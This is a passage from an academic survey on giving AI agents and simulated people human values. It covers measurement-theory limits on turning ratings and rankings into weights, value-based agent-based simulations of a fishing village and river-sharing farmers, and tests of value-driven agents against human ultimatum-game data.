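A more precise instruction can remove the ambiguity. For example, "Choose the most comfortable option with a sustainability score of at least 0.5" and the table of scores completely determine the answer. The designer has then written a constraint in English, which ordinary software could apply. If the instruction is vaguer, the only way to find out which rule the agent follows is to watch it choose between conflicting values, as *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) does.

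A single choice won't identify the rule, since equal weights and the limit of 0.5 both lead to the train. The designer can tell them apart by raising the comfort of the bus from 0 to 0.5. The bus then beats the train by 0.75 to 0.6 with equal weights, but the train is still the most comfortable option permitted under the limit. If the agent switches to the bus in one run and stays with the train in the next, it isn't getting a stable rule from the text.

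## What ranks, ratings and weights of importance permit

With equal weights, the commuter's assistant chose the train because 0.6 is more than 0.5. But someone had to decide that the train scores 0.6 rather than 0.4, and a grounding that only ranks the options doesn't justify either number. Measurement theory, which studies when numbers can represent things in the world, has a test for conclusions that depend on such numbers.

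### Scale types and the test of meaningfulness

A committee of British scientists spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that they disagreed about the meaning of "measurement", and that measurement takes several forms. He defined each type of scale by the changes to its numbers that preserve their information. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), statisticians now call such changes, like switching from inches to centimetres, admissible transformations.

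| Scale | What the numbers record | Admissible transformations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length |

The ordinal scale allows the most freedom in choosing numbers. Luce and Narens (1981) note that two sets of numbers that order the same objects the same way can differ by any strictly increasing function. On an ordinal scale, scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 therefore carry the same information as 0, 0.01 and 500.

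Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turn this into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if no admissible transformation of its numbers can change whether it is true. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius (37.8 °C and 43.3 °C), so "today is 10% hotter" is meaningless. "January was warmer on average than February" is meaningful, because converting between the scales doesn't change which average is higher.

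Suppes and Zinnes stress that the test applies to a whole statement. Comparing average temperatures is meaningful even though averaging involves addition, but saying that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's is meaningless. A designer should therefore ask whether "the train is best" remains true under every admissible change, rather than whether she may add scores.

### Rescaling the bus, the train and the car

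The bus scored 1.0 for sustainability and 0 for comfort, the train 0.6 for both, and the car 0 for sustainability and 1.0 for comfort. The table gives the totals with both weights fixed at 0.5.

| Change to the scores | Bus | Train | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lower both of the train's scores to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Double every comfort score | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Add 1 to every comfort score | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
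| Double every score on both values | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Lowering the train's scores keeps the order of the options on each value but moves the train from first place to last. If the scores are only ordinal, "the train is best" is therefore meaningless. Doubling the comfort scores keeps both the order and the relative size of the differences on each value but puts the car first, so a separate interval scale for each value isn't enough. The last two changes leave the train first. A weighted sum therefore needs interval scores with a common unit, although each value can have its own zero.

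Doubling the comfort scores and halving the weight of comfort leaves the result unchanged. A weight is therefore a rate of exchange between two units, and "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the units are known. In the original table, each value is scored from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, so equal weights mean that the gain in comfort from bus to car is worth as much as the gain in sustainability from car to bus.

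Programs that rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 can change this rate without the modeller intending it. If the commuter sells her car, only the bus and the train remain. The bus is now the best option for sustainability and the worst for comfort, and the train is the reverse, so after rescaling each scores 1 on one value and 0 on the other. With equal weights they tie, although the train was ahead before and neither trip has changed.

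### Ratings and portraits

The simplest way to find out how important a value is to someone is to ask them to rate it. In one of Schwartz's surveys, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives. A rating of −1 means they oppose the value, 0 means it is not important, and 7 means it is of supreme importance.

Using such ratings directly as weights requires a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero. Suppose the commuter rates sustainability 5 and comfort 3. The bus then gets 5, the train 4.8 and the car 3, so she takes the bus. If the survey had numbered the same nine answers from 1 to 9, her ratings would have been 7 and 5, the totals would have been 7, 7.2 and 5, and she would have taken the train. Schwartz labels zero "not important", which is some reason to keep it there. But even a fixed zero doesn't determine the exchange rate between sustainability and comfort, because she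 gave her ratings without knowing how the program scores comfort.

Portrait questionnaires are less direct. Each item describes a person, for instance someone who thinks it important to be rich, and respondents choose one of six answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the revised questionnaire on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups, meaning that a person's answers to the items for one value tended to agree. This reliability does not show that the six answers are evenly spaced. The lowest answer also does not mark a natural zero, so a designer who uses the scores as weights has no reason to number the answers from 1 to 6 rather than from 0 to 5.

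### Centring

Some people choose high answers for everything. Researchers usually correct for this by *centring*, which means subtracting each person's average answer from all her answers. Here are four imaginary residents who answered on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Resident | Universalism | Security | Hedonism | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1, 0, −1 |
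| Cara | 6 | 2 | 1 | +3, −1, −2 |
| Dina | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Schwartz, whom Borg and Bardi quote in *Centering Ratings on Values*, justifies the correction by arguing that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure a value's importance relative to the person's other values. However, Borg and Bardi report that he recommends raw scores for drawing maps of values, possibly because centring makes little difference there. His manual for the revised portrait questionnaire, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses need centred scores and which should use raw ones.

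Centring gives Ana and Ben identical scores. That is right if Ben just avoids giving high ratings, but wrong if he cares little about any of the three values and mostly acts from habit. His ratings alone can't show which is true.

It also assumes equal steps between the answers. If "very much like me" is more than one point above the next answer, and should count as 9 rather than 6, Ana's centred scores become +3, −1 and −2. She now matches Cara's old profile and no longer matches Ben, whose scores have not changed.

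Centred scores make poor weights because some are negative unless all are zero. A program that gave hedonism a weight of −1 for Ana would steer her away from pleasure, although she rated it 4 out of 6.

### Rankings

A person can't rank all her values highly, so rankings avoid the problem that centring is meant to fix. But Ana, Ben and Cara would all produce the same ranking, even though Cara puts universalism far ahead of the rest. If the survey forbids ties, Dina has to invent an order, and a simulation would then treat it as a real priority. Ratings preserve these gaps and ties, but they also reflect people's habits of answering. The choice between rankings and ratings depends partly on the decision rule. An agent that follows strict priority needs only a ranking, while one that balances values also needs the size of the gaps between them.

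A ranking can still support some conclusions about a weighted sum. If the commuter ranks sustainability above comfort, and the scores already share a unit in which such a comparison makes sense, then the weight of sustainability is more than 0.5. The car's total is therefore below 0.5, and the train's is always 0.6, so the car cannot come first. The ranking is not enough to choose between the bus and the train, because the bus has the higher total if the weight of sustainability is above 0.6 and the train does if it is below.

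Designers often convert ranks to weights with a formula. For three values, one formula gives weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and another gives 6 : 3 : 2 (from 1, ½ and ⅓). The top value weighs as much as the other two together under the first formula, and more than them under the second. Nothing the respondent said favours either formula. Osman and d'Inverno suggest letting people give a partial order where that is more intuitive and having a program translate it into numbers, but any such translation adds information that people did not supply.

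Comparing two people's rankings can also add information that the rankings don't contain. Stevens points out that the usual rank-order correlation assumes equal intervals between ranks, although many researchers consider it suitable for ordinal data. A swap between first and second place lowers the correlation as much as a swap between ninth and tenth. A designer who wants to avoid this assumption can count the pairs of values that the two people put in the same order.

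### Best-worst choices

Ranking 19 values at once is hard. In a best-worst survey, respondents instead see a few values at a time and pick the most important and the least important. With four values, one answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the two middle values. After enough sets, the researcher can count how often each value was picked as most important, or fit a model to the choices.

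The Bradley-Terry model, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use to learn groundings, is one such model for choices between pairs. It holds only if the odds multiply. If people choose benevolence over security at odds of 2 to 1, and security over power at 3 to 1, they should choose benevolence over power at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. A researcher can check this before trusting the scores.

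Even when the model fits, the choices don't determine a single type of scale. Suppes and Zinnes work through six ways of turning the same choice frequencies into scores. Some give a ratio scale, and another gives a difference scale, on which the scores can be changed only by adding the same constant to all of them. They conclude that the choice between these can be made only on grounds of convenience. Benevolence could score twice as much as security on a ratio scale and 0.69 points more on a difference scale. Both express the same 2 to 1 odds of choosing benevolence over security, so the survey does not show that benevolence is "twice as important" in any further sense.

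Scores fitted this way also mix importance with consistency. If a person always picks benevolence over security, her answers show which she prefers but not by how much, because moving the two scores further apart always improves the model's fit. The same problem affects a grounding. If travellers agree more reliably about which of two routes is cheaper than about which is more comfortable, the program will record larger differences in cost efficiency, whether or not those differences matter more to anyone.

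Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure how well a learned grounding fits by counting the pairs it ranks in the same order as people do. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores for one value does not change this count. A perfect result therefore confirms the order of the scores within each value, but is no evidence that the distances between them are right.

### Trade-off questions

A weighted sum needs a rate of exchange, and a researcher can ask for it directly. Suppose the commuter compares imaginary trips that differ only in carbon emissions and whether she gets a seat. For each trip on which she has to stand, the researcher raises the emissions of a trip with a seat until the commuter finds the two equally good.

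| Emissions when standing | Equally good trip with a seat |
|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3 kg |
| 3 kg | 5 kg |
| 5 kg | 9 kg |

In each row, a seat makes up for the extra emissions. The steps from 2 to 3 kg, from 3 to 5 kg and from 5 to 9 kg are therefore equally bad for her, although they get larger in kilograms. The researcher can score 2, 3, 5 and 9 kg as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for sustainability. A seat is worth one of these steps, so it adds 1 point for comfort. The scores have equal intervals and a common unit, and she did not have to give a number for the importance of anything.

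Luce and Suppes describe the theory behind this, additive conjoint measurement, in *Representational Measurement Theory*. It works only if the person's judgements meet certain conditions. One is independence, which here means that she prefers a seat to standing at every level of emissions. Another is the Thomsen condition, which the researcher can test. Suppose she also finds a 5 kg trip in first class as good as a 3 kg trip with an ordinary seat. Since she has already judged a 5 kg trip standing as good as a 9 kg trip with a seat, she should find a 3 kg trip standing as good as a 9 kg trip in first class. If she doesn't, no pair of scores can be added up to represent her judgements.

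If the conditions hold, and there are enough levels to compare, any other correct pair of scores has the form

ψ′ₛ = rψₛ + bₛ and ψ′꜀ = rψ꜀ + b꜀

where ψₛ and ψ꜀ are the scores for sustainability and comfort. The zeros bₛ and b꜀ can differ, but the unit r must be the same for both. These are exactly the changes that leave the commuter's choice of the train standing.

The method demands a lot from people, who may struggle to say exactly how many kilograms of emissions a seat is worth. The resulting rate also applies only to the trips they were asked about. A commuter's answers show how she trades seats against emissions on her way to work, which doesn't establish a general rate between comfort and sustainability.

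### Averaging importance in a taxonomy

Importance can also come from a calculation. In Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomy, someone may have rated only the specific values at the bottom, and the program then works out how important the general ones are. Osman and d'Inverno require a parent's importance to be an aggregate of its children's, and want the aggregation to have three properties:

- *Symmetry*: the order of the children makes no difference.
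- *Idempotence*: if all the children have the same importance, so does the parent.
- *Monotonicity*: raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Idempotence and monotonicity keep the parent's importance between that of its least important child and that of its most important child. Together, the three properties require some kind of average, and Osman and d'Inverno choose the arithmetic mean.

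The mean fails the test of meaningfulness if the ratings are ordinal. In this example, a resident rates the three parts of security and of universalism on a scale from −1 to 7. In the fourth column, the top answer counts as 5 instead of 7, and the answers 5 and 6 count as values just above 4, so the order of the answers stays the same.

| Value | Ratings of its parts | Mean | Mean with the top answer at 5 | Median in both cases |
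|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 7, 3, 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Universalism | 4, 4, 3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4 |

By the mean, security is more important in one version and universalism in the other. By the median, universalism comes first in both because, as Stevens explains, the middle item stays in the middle under every change that preserves order.

The median also has all three of the properties that Osman and d'Inverno want. With an even number of children, the program would have to take the lower or the upper of the two middle ratings, because averaging them would reintroduce the mean. The drawback is that the median can miss large changes in the ratings. If the resident's lowest rating for universalism fell from 3 to −1, its median would still be 4.

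Changing the range of the ratings causes a similar problem. Osman and d'Inverno use numbers from −1 to 1 in their example, partly to allow degrees of opposition. Suppose a parent node has one child node that a person opposes and another that she considers supremely important. On Schwartz's scale, the mean of −1 and 7 is 3, so the parent is important to her. If a program converts the two answers to −1 and 1, the mean is 0, and the parent has no importance.

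Even with perfect interval ratings, the importance computed for a value can depend on properties that a community doesn't use. In the fairness taxonomy for uHelp, the community that supports older people gave the division of tasks an importance of 0.9 and switched off both reciprocity properties by setting them to 0. If the program skips nodes without an importance, the reciprocity branch gets 0, the other branch gets 0.9, and fairness as a whole gets their average, 0.45. If the designers had deleted the reciprocity branch, fairness would have got 0.9. The community appears to care half as much about fairness because it shares a taxonomy with people who define fairness differently.

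### The case for treating ratings as interval data

Most researchers average ratings anyway, and Stevens did not want to forbid it. He wrote that there is "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for taking means of ordinal data, because it often leads to fruitful results. The means are wrong only to the extent that the steps between answers are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting to statistical software that uses Stevens's types to guide an analysis. They argue that this practice ignores long-standing criticisms of the typology and several decades of progress in data analysis.

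A mathematical argument also supports the practice. People can often compare differences, such as whether the gap between two values is larger than the gap between two others. With only three values, such judgements barely constrain the scores. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, the scores are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the third could be any number above 2 without changing which gap is larger. But with 20 or more items, and no extremely large or small gaps, the comparisons constrain the scores tightly enough to give something close to an interval scale. This argument applies only if people have compared the gaps, which ordinary rating questions don't require them to do.

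A designer can also work out how wrong the intervals would have to be to reverse a conclusion. In the example of security and universalism, if the other answers are evenly spaced, the means change places only when the top answer is scored below 6. Someone who thinks "supreme importance" is at least a full step above the answer below it, which is already at 6, can keep the conclusion. For the commuter, the train wins with equal weights as long as its two scores add up to more than 1. This is true whenever the train is closer to the best option than to the worst on both values, which she may be able to judge without any scale.

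This makes the defence strongest for averages over large groups and for choices with a clear winner. It is weakest where a program compares an individual's score with a fixed threshold, because stretching the scale slightly can move the score across the threshold.

### Values without a rate of exchange

Trade-off questions assume that a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Luce and Suppes's theory includes this assumption as the *Archimedean condition*, which requires that enough equal steps on a value, however small, add up to more than any given difference. A person who would refuse higher emissions no matter how much comfort she gained violates the condition, and additive scores cannot represent her preferences over an unlimited range of trips.

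Such values are often called incommensurable. The word comes from Greek geometry, where Euclid called two magnitudes incommensurable if they are not both whole multiples of some third magnitude, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. The classic example is the side and diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still visibly longer, and its ratio to the side is exactly √2. Philosophers who call values incommensurable mean something stronger, either that no rate of exchange connects them or that some options cannot be ranked at all.

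An argument associated with Joseph Raz holds that refusing certain trades is part of what it means to hold a value. On this view, someone who would end a friendship for a large enough payment has misunderstood friendship, and asking her for the exact sum would not measure how much she values it. Critics reply that people make such trades constantly. A hospital that buys a scanner instead of hiring nurses has weighed one group of patients against another, even if nobody wrote down an exchange rate. But the purchase shows only that the hospital had to choose, not that there was a correct rate or that the hospital would use the same one next year.

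The *small-improvement argument* concerns ranking. Suppose a woman has to choose between caring for her father at home and a teaching post abroad, and judges neither to be better. If they were equally good, an extra €500 a year would make the post better. But even with the extra money, she judges neither to be better. The options were therefore not equal, so "better", "worse" and "equal" do not cover every case. Ruth Chang has proposed a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Numbers can't express it, because if two numbers differ, one is larger.

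The same pattern can arise when someone can't compare things precisely. A person judging metal rods by eye may see no difference between the first and the second, or between the second and the third, yet see that the first is longer than the third. The woman may likewise be too unsure of her comparison for €500 to settle it, even though one option is better. We can't tell from her hesitation alone which explanation is right.

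Both explanations give an agent designer reason not to force a complete ranking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention that incommensurable values can leave people's preferences incomplete, but they define a value system as a weak order, which ranks every pair of options. A limit or an order of priority represents a strict refusal to trade one value for another better than a weight does. A very large weight can have the same effect only while the options stay the same. For example, if the smallest difference in sustainability between options is 0.1 and comfort varies by at most 1, weighting sustainability more than ten times as heavily as comfort gives it strict priority. Adding an option that differs in sustainability by only 0.01 can end that priority.

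When the problem is hesitation, the program can store a range of weights and prefer one option to another only if it scores higher across the whole range. Suppose the commuter can say only that the weight of sustainability is between 0.3 and 0.7. The bus then scores between 0.3 and 0.7, while the train scores 0.6 at every weight in that range, so the program ranks neither above the other. If new seats raise the train's comfort to 0.65, the train is better than before, but it still scores lower than the bus when the weight is 0.7, so the two remain unranked. The program thus reproduces the small-improvement pattern without assuming a cause for it, and can ask her which trip she wants.

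## Building simulated people who decide by values

When the commuter's weights don't settle a choice, her assistant can ask her, but a simulated person has nobody to ask. The simulation's decision rule therefore has to produce an action every time, often thousands of times in one run.

An agent-based social simulation contains many simulated people, who act, affect one another and produce patterns that none of them chose. Researchers use these models to test policies without disturbing a real community. In *Value Based Agents for Social Simulation of Fishery Management*, Heidari and Dignum (2017) aim to explore how new fishing policies affect villages that live from fishing. A lower quota, for example, can reduce work in the fish factory and drive families away.

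Values are fairly stable, apply to new options, and let villagers differ in their priorities. A fixed habit, such as "fish if your father fished", doesn't tell a villager what to do with an option that didn't exist before, and villagers who all maximise their income do the same thing when they are in the same position. Values also let a modeller explain the villagers' choices in ordinary words. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019) argue in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* that simulations are stronger if people can understand why the agents act as they do.

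In *Simulations with Values*, Heidari, Jensen and Dignum accept that goals and norms govern most day-to-day behaviour. They consider values relevant mainly to large decisions such as changing jobs or moving house, which simulations often model.

### The fishing village

Heidari and colleagues start from Schwartz's ten values and give each agent an importance τ between 0 and 100 for every value. Two conditions, based on Schwartz's circle, limit the combinations:

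- The importance of two values can differ by at most *c* for each step between them on the circle.
- The importances of two opposite values must add up to between 100 − *c*/2 and 100 + *c*/2.

They prefer *c* = 20. A villager with an importance of 70 for universalism must then have between 20 and 40 for power.

If the model includes all ten values, they form five opposite pairs, so the second condition keeps the average importance each villager gives them between 45 and 55. This means no villager can care a lot about everything or care about very little.

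Importance alone doesn't determine what a villager does. As in Cranefield and colleagues' model, each value also has a level that actions raise and time lowers. Heidari and colleagues picture it as a water tank with a level λ between 0 and 100, which loses 5 points per tick, or quarter of a month. The urgency of a value, which they call its priority, is

ρ = −((λ − τ) / τ) × 100

It is 100 for an empty tank and 0 when the level equals the importance. An action that serves the value raises the level by

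(100 − τ) × σ

where σ reflects the size of the action. It is 1 for choosing a job, 2 for organising a village event, and 0.2 for attending one or deciding whether to donate to the council. Important values fill more slowly, so villagers have to act on them more often.

A *value tree* connects an abstract value at the top to actions at the bottom, with more concrete values in between. Universalism, for example, branches into care for the weak, social justice and unity with nature. The agent finds the most urgent value, keeps only the actions in that value's tree and chooses among them using other criteria, such as norms or goals.

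Consider an imaginary villager who is choosing a job. The model of the village uses only four of the ten values.

| Value | Importance τ | Level λ | Urgency ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 70 | 42 | 40 |
| Self-direction | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Tradition | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Power | 20 | 19 | 5 |

Universalism is her most urgent value, so the filter keeps jobs such as fisher, captain and caretaker for the elderly. If only the fishing boat has a vacancy, she becomes a fisher, and her universalism level rises by 30, to 72. Her justification, taken from the path through the tree, is that she fishes to be close to nature. Another villager could take the same job out of respect for tradition, which would fill only his tradition tank.

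The selection rule printed in the paper is backwards. It picks the value with the smallest ρ, in this case power, which needs the least attention. The surrounding text makes clear that agents should fill the most urgent tank first.

The formula also makes values she hardly cares about become urgent quickly, because ρ divides by the importance. One tick later, if she does nothing else, every level has dropped by 5. Power is at 14 and its urgency has jumped from 5 to 30, equal to self-direction's and far above universalism's 4. She would now refuse to donate to the council, since keeping her money serves both power and self-direction. If the program compared plain shortfalls (τ − λ) instead, power would rank third.

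Very important values cause the opposite problem. When a value's importance is above 75, donating or attending an event adds less than the 5 points that drain away each tick. At 100, no action adds anything, so a villager can never satisfy that value.

### What happened in the village

Heidari and colleagues show results across 1,000 ticks, or about 21 years, for two sets of value priorities. Self-direction and tradition each have an importance of 50 in both sets. The first set gives power an importance of 80 and universalism 30, while the second gives power 20 and universalism 70.

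The universalist village almost always had as many fishers as it could take, and their catch kept the factory busy. In the power-oriented village fewer people fished, so the factory had fewer jobs and more people worked outside the village. The villagers cared equally about tradition, which factory work serves, and self-direction, which outside work serves, so the difference in where they worked came from the supply of fish.

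The number of fishers is weaker evidence, because the designers had put fishing in the universalism tree. Heidari and colleagues say that a sound model should make harm to the environment less likely when universalism is high, yet here high universalism leads more people to fish. The trees can't correct this because they end in actions, whereas Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy ends in properties that can be checked. Fishing therefore counts as satisfying universalism even if the sea is nearly empty.

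*Fishery village with values*, a thesis on the same simulation, reports that the tanks let agents satisfy their most important value through their job and other values in their leisure time. It also reports a limitation, which is that agents without norms or goals spend all their money and can then no longer act on their values.

### Policy-makers with values of their own

The people who make the rules also have values. In *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega therefore represent the values of both policy-makers and the people subject to their policies. Policy-makers express their values in *means*, such as limits and permissions, and *ends*, which they track with indicators. The people subject to a policy judge it by their own standards.

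Their example is a simplified model of farmers who share a river for 30 years. It compares two policies:

| | Productivist policy | Environmentalist policy |
|---|---|---|
| Water limit per hectare per year | 10,000 m³ | 1,000 m³ |
| May farms expand? | Yes | No |
| Order of irrigation depends on | Location | Money |
| Main measure of success | Average money per farmer | River flow |

Productivist farmers care about their money and their water supply. Environmentalist farmers care mostly about the water left in the river and less about money. Each farmer is either happy or unhappy. Happy farmers respect the water limit. Unhappy productivists may ignore it when they are short of money, and expand their farms when they have enough and the policy allows it. Environmentalists always respect the limit, and unhappy ones who can afford it halve their water use.

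With equal numbers of both kinds, each policy did better by its own measure. Average money rose faster under the productivist policy, but the river repeatedly fell below the recommended flow. The environmentalist policy kept differences in money smaller. A single score for "the better policy" would have hidden that the two groups of policy-makers were measuring different things.

Perello-Moragues and Noriega then kept the productivist policy and varied the mix of farmers. In a community of environmentalists, nearly half were happy even under this policy, because they chose to leave water in the river. When productivists joined, they used more water, which made the environmentalists unhappy. This can't happen in the fishing village, where each villager's satisfaction depends only on her own actions. A community of productivists was never completely happy, even with a loose limit, because their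 growing farms needed more water than the river could supply.

The model doesn't need an exchange rate between money and river flow. In *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem* (2019), the same researchers do assume that values can be measured on a common scale, to make simulations easier to build, and they want modellers to state how they combine the indicators.

The choice of indicators can create a conflict between values that don't otherwise conflict. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues, in *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, translate public values into a city's water policy. One indicator of equal opportunities is the share of households that use less than 100 litres per person per day, because very low use can be a sign of poor access. But the policy also encourages people not to waste water. If a campaign persuades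 well-off households to cut their use to 95 litres per person per day, the city will appear less fair.

### When the priorities themselves change

When a villager leaves a job on a boat for one in a factory, her tank levels have changed, but the importance of each of her values has not. To simulate a population that becomes more environmentalist over a generation, a modeller has to let the importance of values change too.

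In *Dynamic Value-based Cognitive Architectures*, a model Bart de Bruin published in the Computational Model Library in 2021, each agent represents an individual with Schwartz's values and a set of character traits. Persuasion by others and events in the agent's life can alter its priorities, but these influences first pass through "perception thermometers", buffers that the traits control. The same argument can therefore change two agents' priorities by different amounts.

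Psychology gives some guidance on how fast simulated people's priorities should change. *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems* (Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues, 2024) reports that values usually form before adulthood and may change afterwards only in serious crises or after events such as moving abroad. *The Dynamics of Human Values* (2025), a thesis that follows people over time, finds that values and attitudes influence each other gradually. A modeller would need a good reason to let a few conversations reverse an adult's priorities.

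In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) model the values of a whole society. Their agents meet needs with technologies that can cause moral problems. A society that burns coal but doesn't value sustainability, for instance, notices the environmental damage only once it passes a threshold. The society can then give sustainability more importance, either temporarily or permanently, or look for a new technology. Values that aren't needed to address any problem gradually disappear, at a rate set by the society's "value memory".

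De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times with different settings. When value memory was below 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, societies mostly discovered problems only after they had become severe. With longer memories, societies more often noticed problems through values they already had, and the total severity was lower. Part of this result follows from the model's assumption that values help people notice problems early. The runs also showed that most of the benefit comes from the first 20 points of memory. De Wildt and van de Poel present the model as a test of whether a philosophical theory can produce familiar patterns, such as sudden moral revolutions, and leave its fit to real societies for later research.

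### What comes from data

Each of these models combines established findings with assumptions that the modeller had to make.

| Model | Taken from data or earlier research | Invented for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing village | Schwartz's circle, which rests on surveys | Value trees, tank rules, villagers' priorities |
| Farmers and river | Simplified agricultural data and practices | Two types of farmer, their proportions, rules for happiness |
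| Dynamic architecture | Theories of values and character traits | Perception thermometers |
| Value change in a society | A philosophical theory of value change | Technologies, thresholds, value memory |

Survey data on values would be most useful for setting the agents' value priorities. Melnyk and colleagues introduce eight models from a special section of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*, including de Wildt and van de Poel's. Three use the European Social Survey for calibration, one uses interviews, and four have no empirical data on values. One of the three simulates food choices to explore why people who favour sustainable food often don't buy it.

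Even a perfect survey of people's value priorities would leave much of a model undetermined. The survey could show that the residents of a fishing village care about tradition, but not whether they think factory work supports tradition. Researchers would have to ask about that separately.

### The choices that decide the result

The link between actions and values probably matters most. In the simulated village, being unemployed serves tradition just as factory work does, so a villager with no job can fill her tradition tank month after month. A real villager might feel that she was letting her family down. Heidari and colleagues let agents have different parts of a tree, which helps when people disagree about what an action means. In their example, one agent buys an electric car to help the environment, and another takes public transport because she thinks the batteries do too much damage.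 But the modeller still has to decide how many agents hold each view.

Thresholds can turn small differences into large ones. Homeless villagers may leave if at least half of their values are below the threshold. The villager who became a fisher started with all four values below it, although power was only one point short. The model would treat her the same if all four were at zero. Similarly, the farmers are either happy or unhappy, and which one they are can determine whether they obey the water limit. A modeller can move each threshold slightly and check whether the pattern still appears.

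If agents have norms and habits as well as values, the modeller must decide which the program applies first. Suppose the village has a norm that children follow their parents into the factory. If the program applies values first, the villager's urgent universalism removes the factory job before the norm can have any effect. If it applies the norm first, the factory is the only job left and her universalism has no effect. Mercuur and colleagues treat values as the static part of behaviour and norms as the part that changes, and they found this useful when comparing agents with people in a bargaining game. The fishing village has no norms and gives habit little weight, because keeping a job fills a tank exactly as much as switching to a new one. Some of the movement between the factory and outside work might disappear if the model penalised changing jobs.

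The modeller also needs a source for the villagers' profiles. Survey answers don't fit the village's conditions without adjustment. If a resident chooses the fifth of six answers for universalism and the fourth for power, these become 80 and 60 on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 100. Their sum is 140, which exceeds the limit of 110. The modeller can exclude her, loosen the limit or centre her answers, and each choice produces a different population.

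Matching the survey's averages isn't enough either. If half the villagers have priorities of 80 for power and 30 for universalism, and the other half have 20 and 70, both values average 50. A vote on a fishing quota could split this village, but it would not split one where everyone has 50 for both.

Modellers can test these choices before they have any data on behaviour. Melnyk and colleagues describe a pandemic simulation that switches the agents' values on and off to measure their effect. De Wildt and van de Poel vary many settings at once and search for the ranges that lead to a given outcome. A simpler test for the fishing village would be to move fishing from the universalism tree to the power tree and run both sets of priorities again. If the power-oriented village then had more fishers, the original difference would have come from that link.

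## Testing whether value-driven agents behave like people

Moving fishing to another value tree would show how much the simulated village depends on its designers' choices, but not whether real villagers decide that way. Testing that requires comparing the model with human data that nobody used to set it up, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost anything it is fitted to. The model also has to predict that data better than a simpler one without values, because otherwise the values only label the behaviour and don't help explain it.

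### Dividing money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people have rejected offers as high as 40% of the sum.

Mercuur and colleagues compared the behavior of simulated players with 5,950 demands and replies from five experiments with people. A typical experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who stayed anonymous, kept their roles and met a new partner each round. Proposers demanded an average of 562 in the first round, with the sum rescaled to 1,000, and responders accepted 81% of the demands. Over ten rounds, the average demand rose slightly, while acceptance dipped and then recovered.

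There were four kinds of simulated group:

- *Money-maximisers* are the baseline. They learn from experience, choosing a demand or a threshold more often the more money it has earned them.
- *Value agents* weigh wealth against fairness and never learn.
- *Norm agents* do what they think the other side expects. A responder accepts any demand up to the average she has seen. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand he has seen rejected and the highest he has seen accepted.
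- *Mixed groups* contain some value agents and some norm agents.

A value agent judges an amount of money *r* by

u(r) = −W / (w(r) + d) − F / (f(r) + d)

W and F are the importance of wealth and fairness, which always add up to 2, and d is a constant. The satisfaction of wealth, w(r), grows with the amount, while the satisfaction of fairness, f(r), is highest at an even split. The proposer demands the amount with the highest *u*. The responder compares her share with a rejection, which counts as perfectly fair but worth no money.

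Human demands follow a bell curve, and Mercuur and colleagues chose the formula above because it was the only one of three candidates that could produce that pattern. A weighted sum would have been simpler, but every proposer would then have demanded either half the money or all of it, depending on whether wealth was more than twice as important to her as fairness.

| First round | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
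|---|---|---|---|
| People | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Money-maximisers | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

A model passed if its averages fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the human averages. These intervals were 547 to 576 for demands and 76% to 85% for acceptance. Only the value agents passed on both. The money-maximisers could make realistic demands only because responders rejected far more often than people do. Changing the norm agents' starting behaviour could make their demands realistic, but their acceptance rate always settled near 50% or 100%. In mixed groups, demands stayed realistic when up to half the agents were norm agents, but acceptance rates stayed realistic only when very few were.

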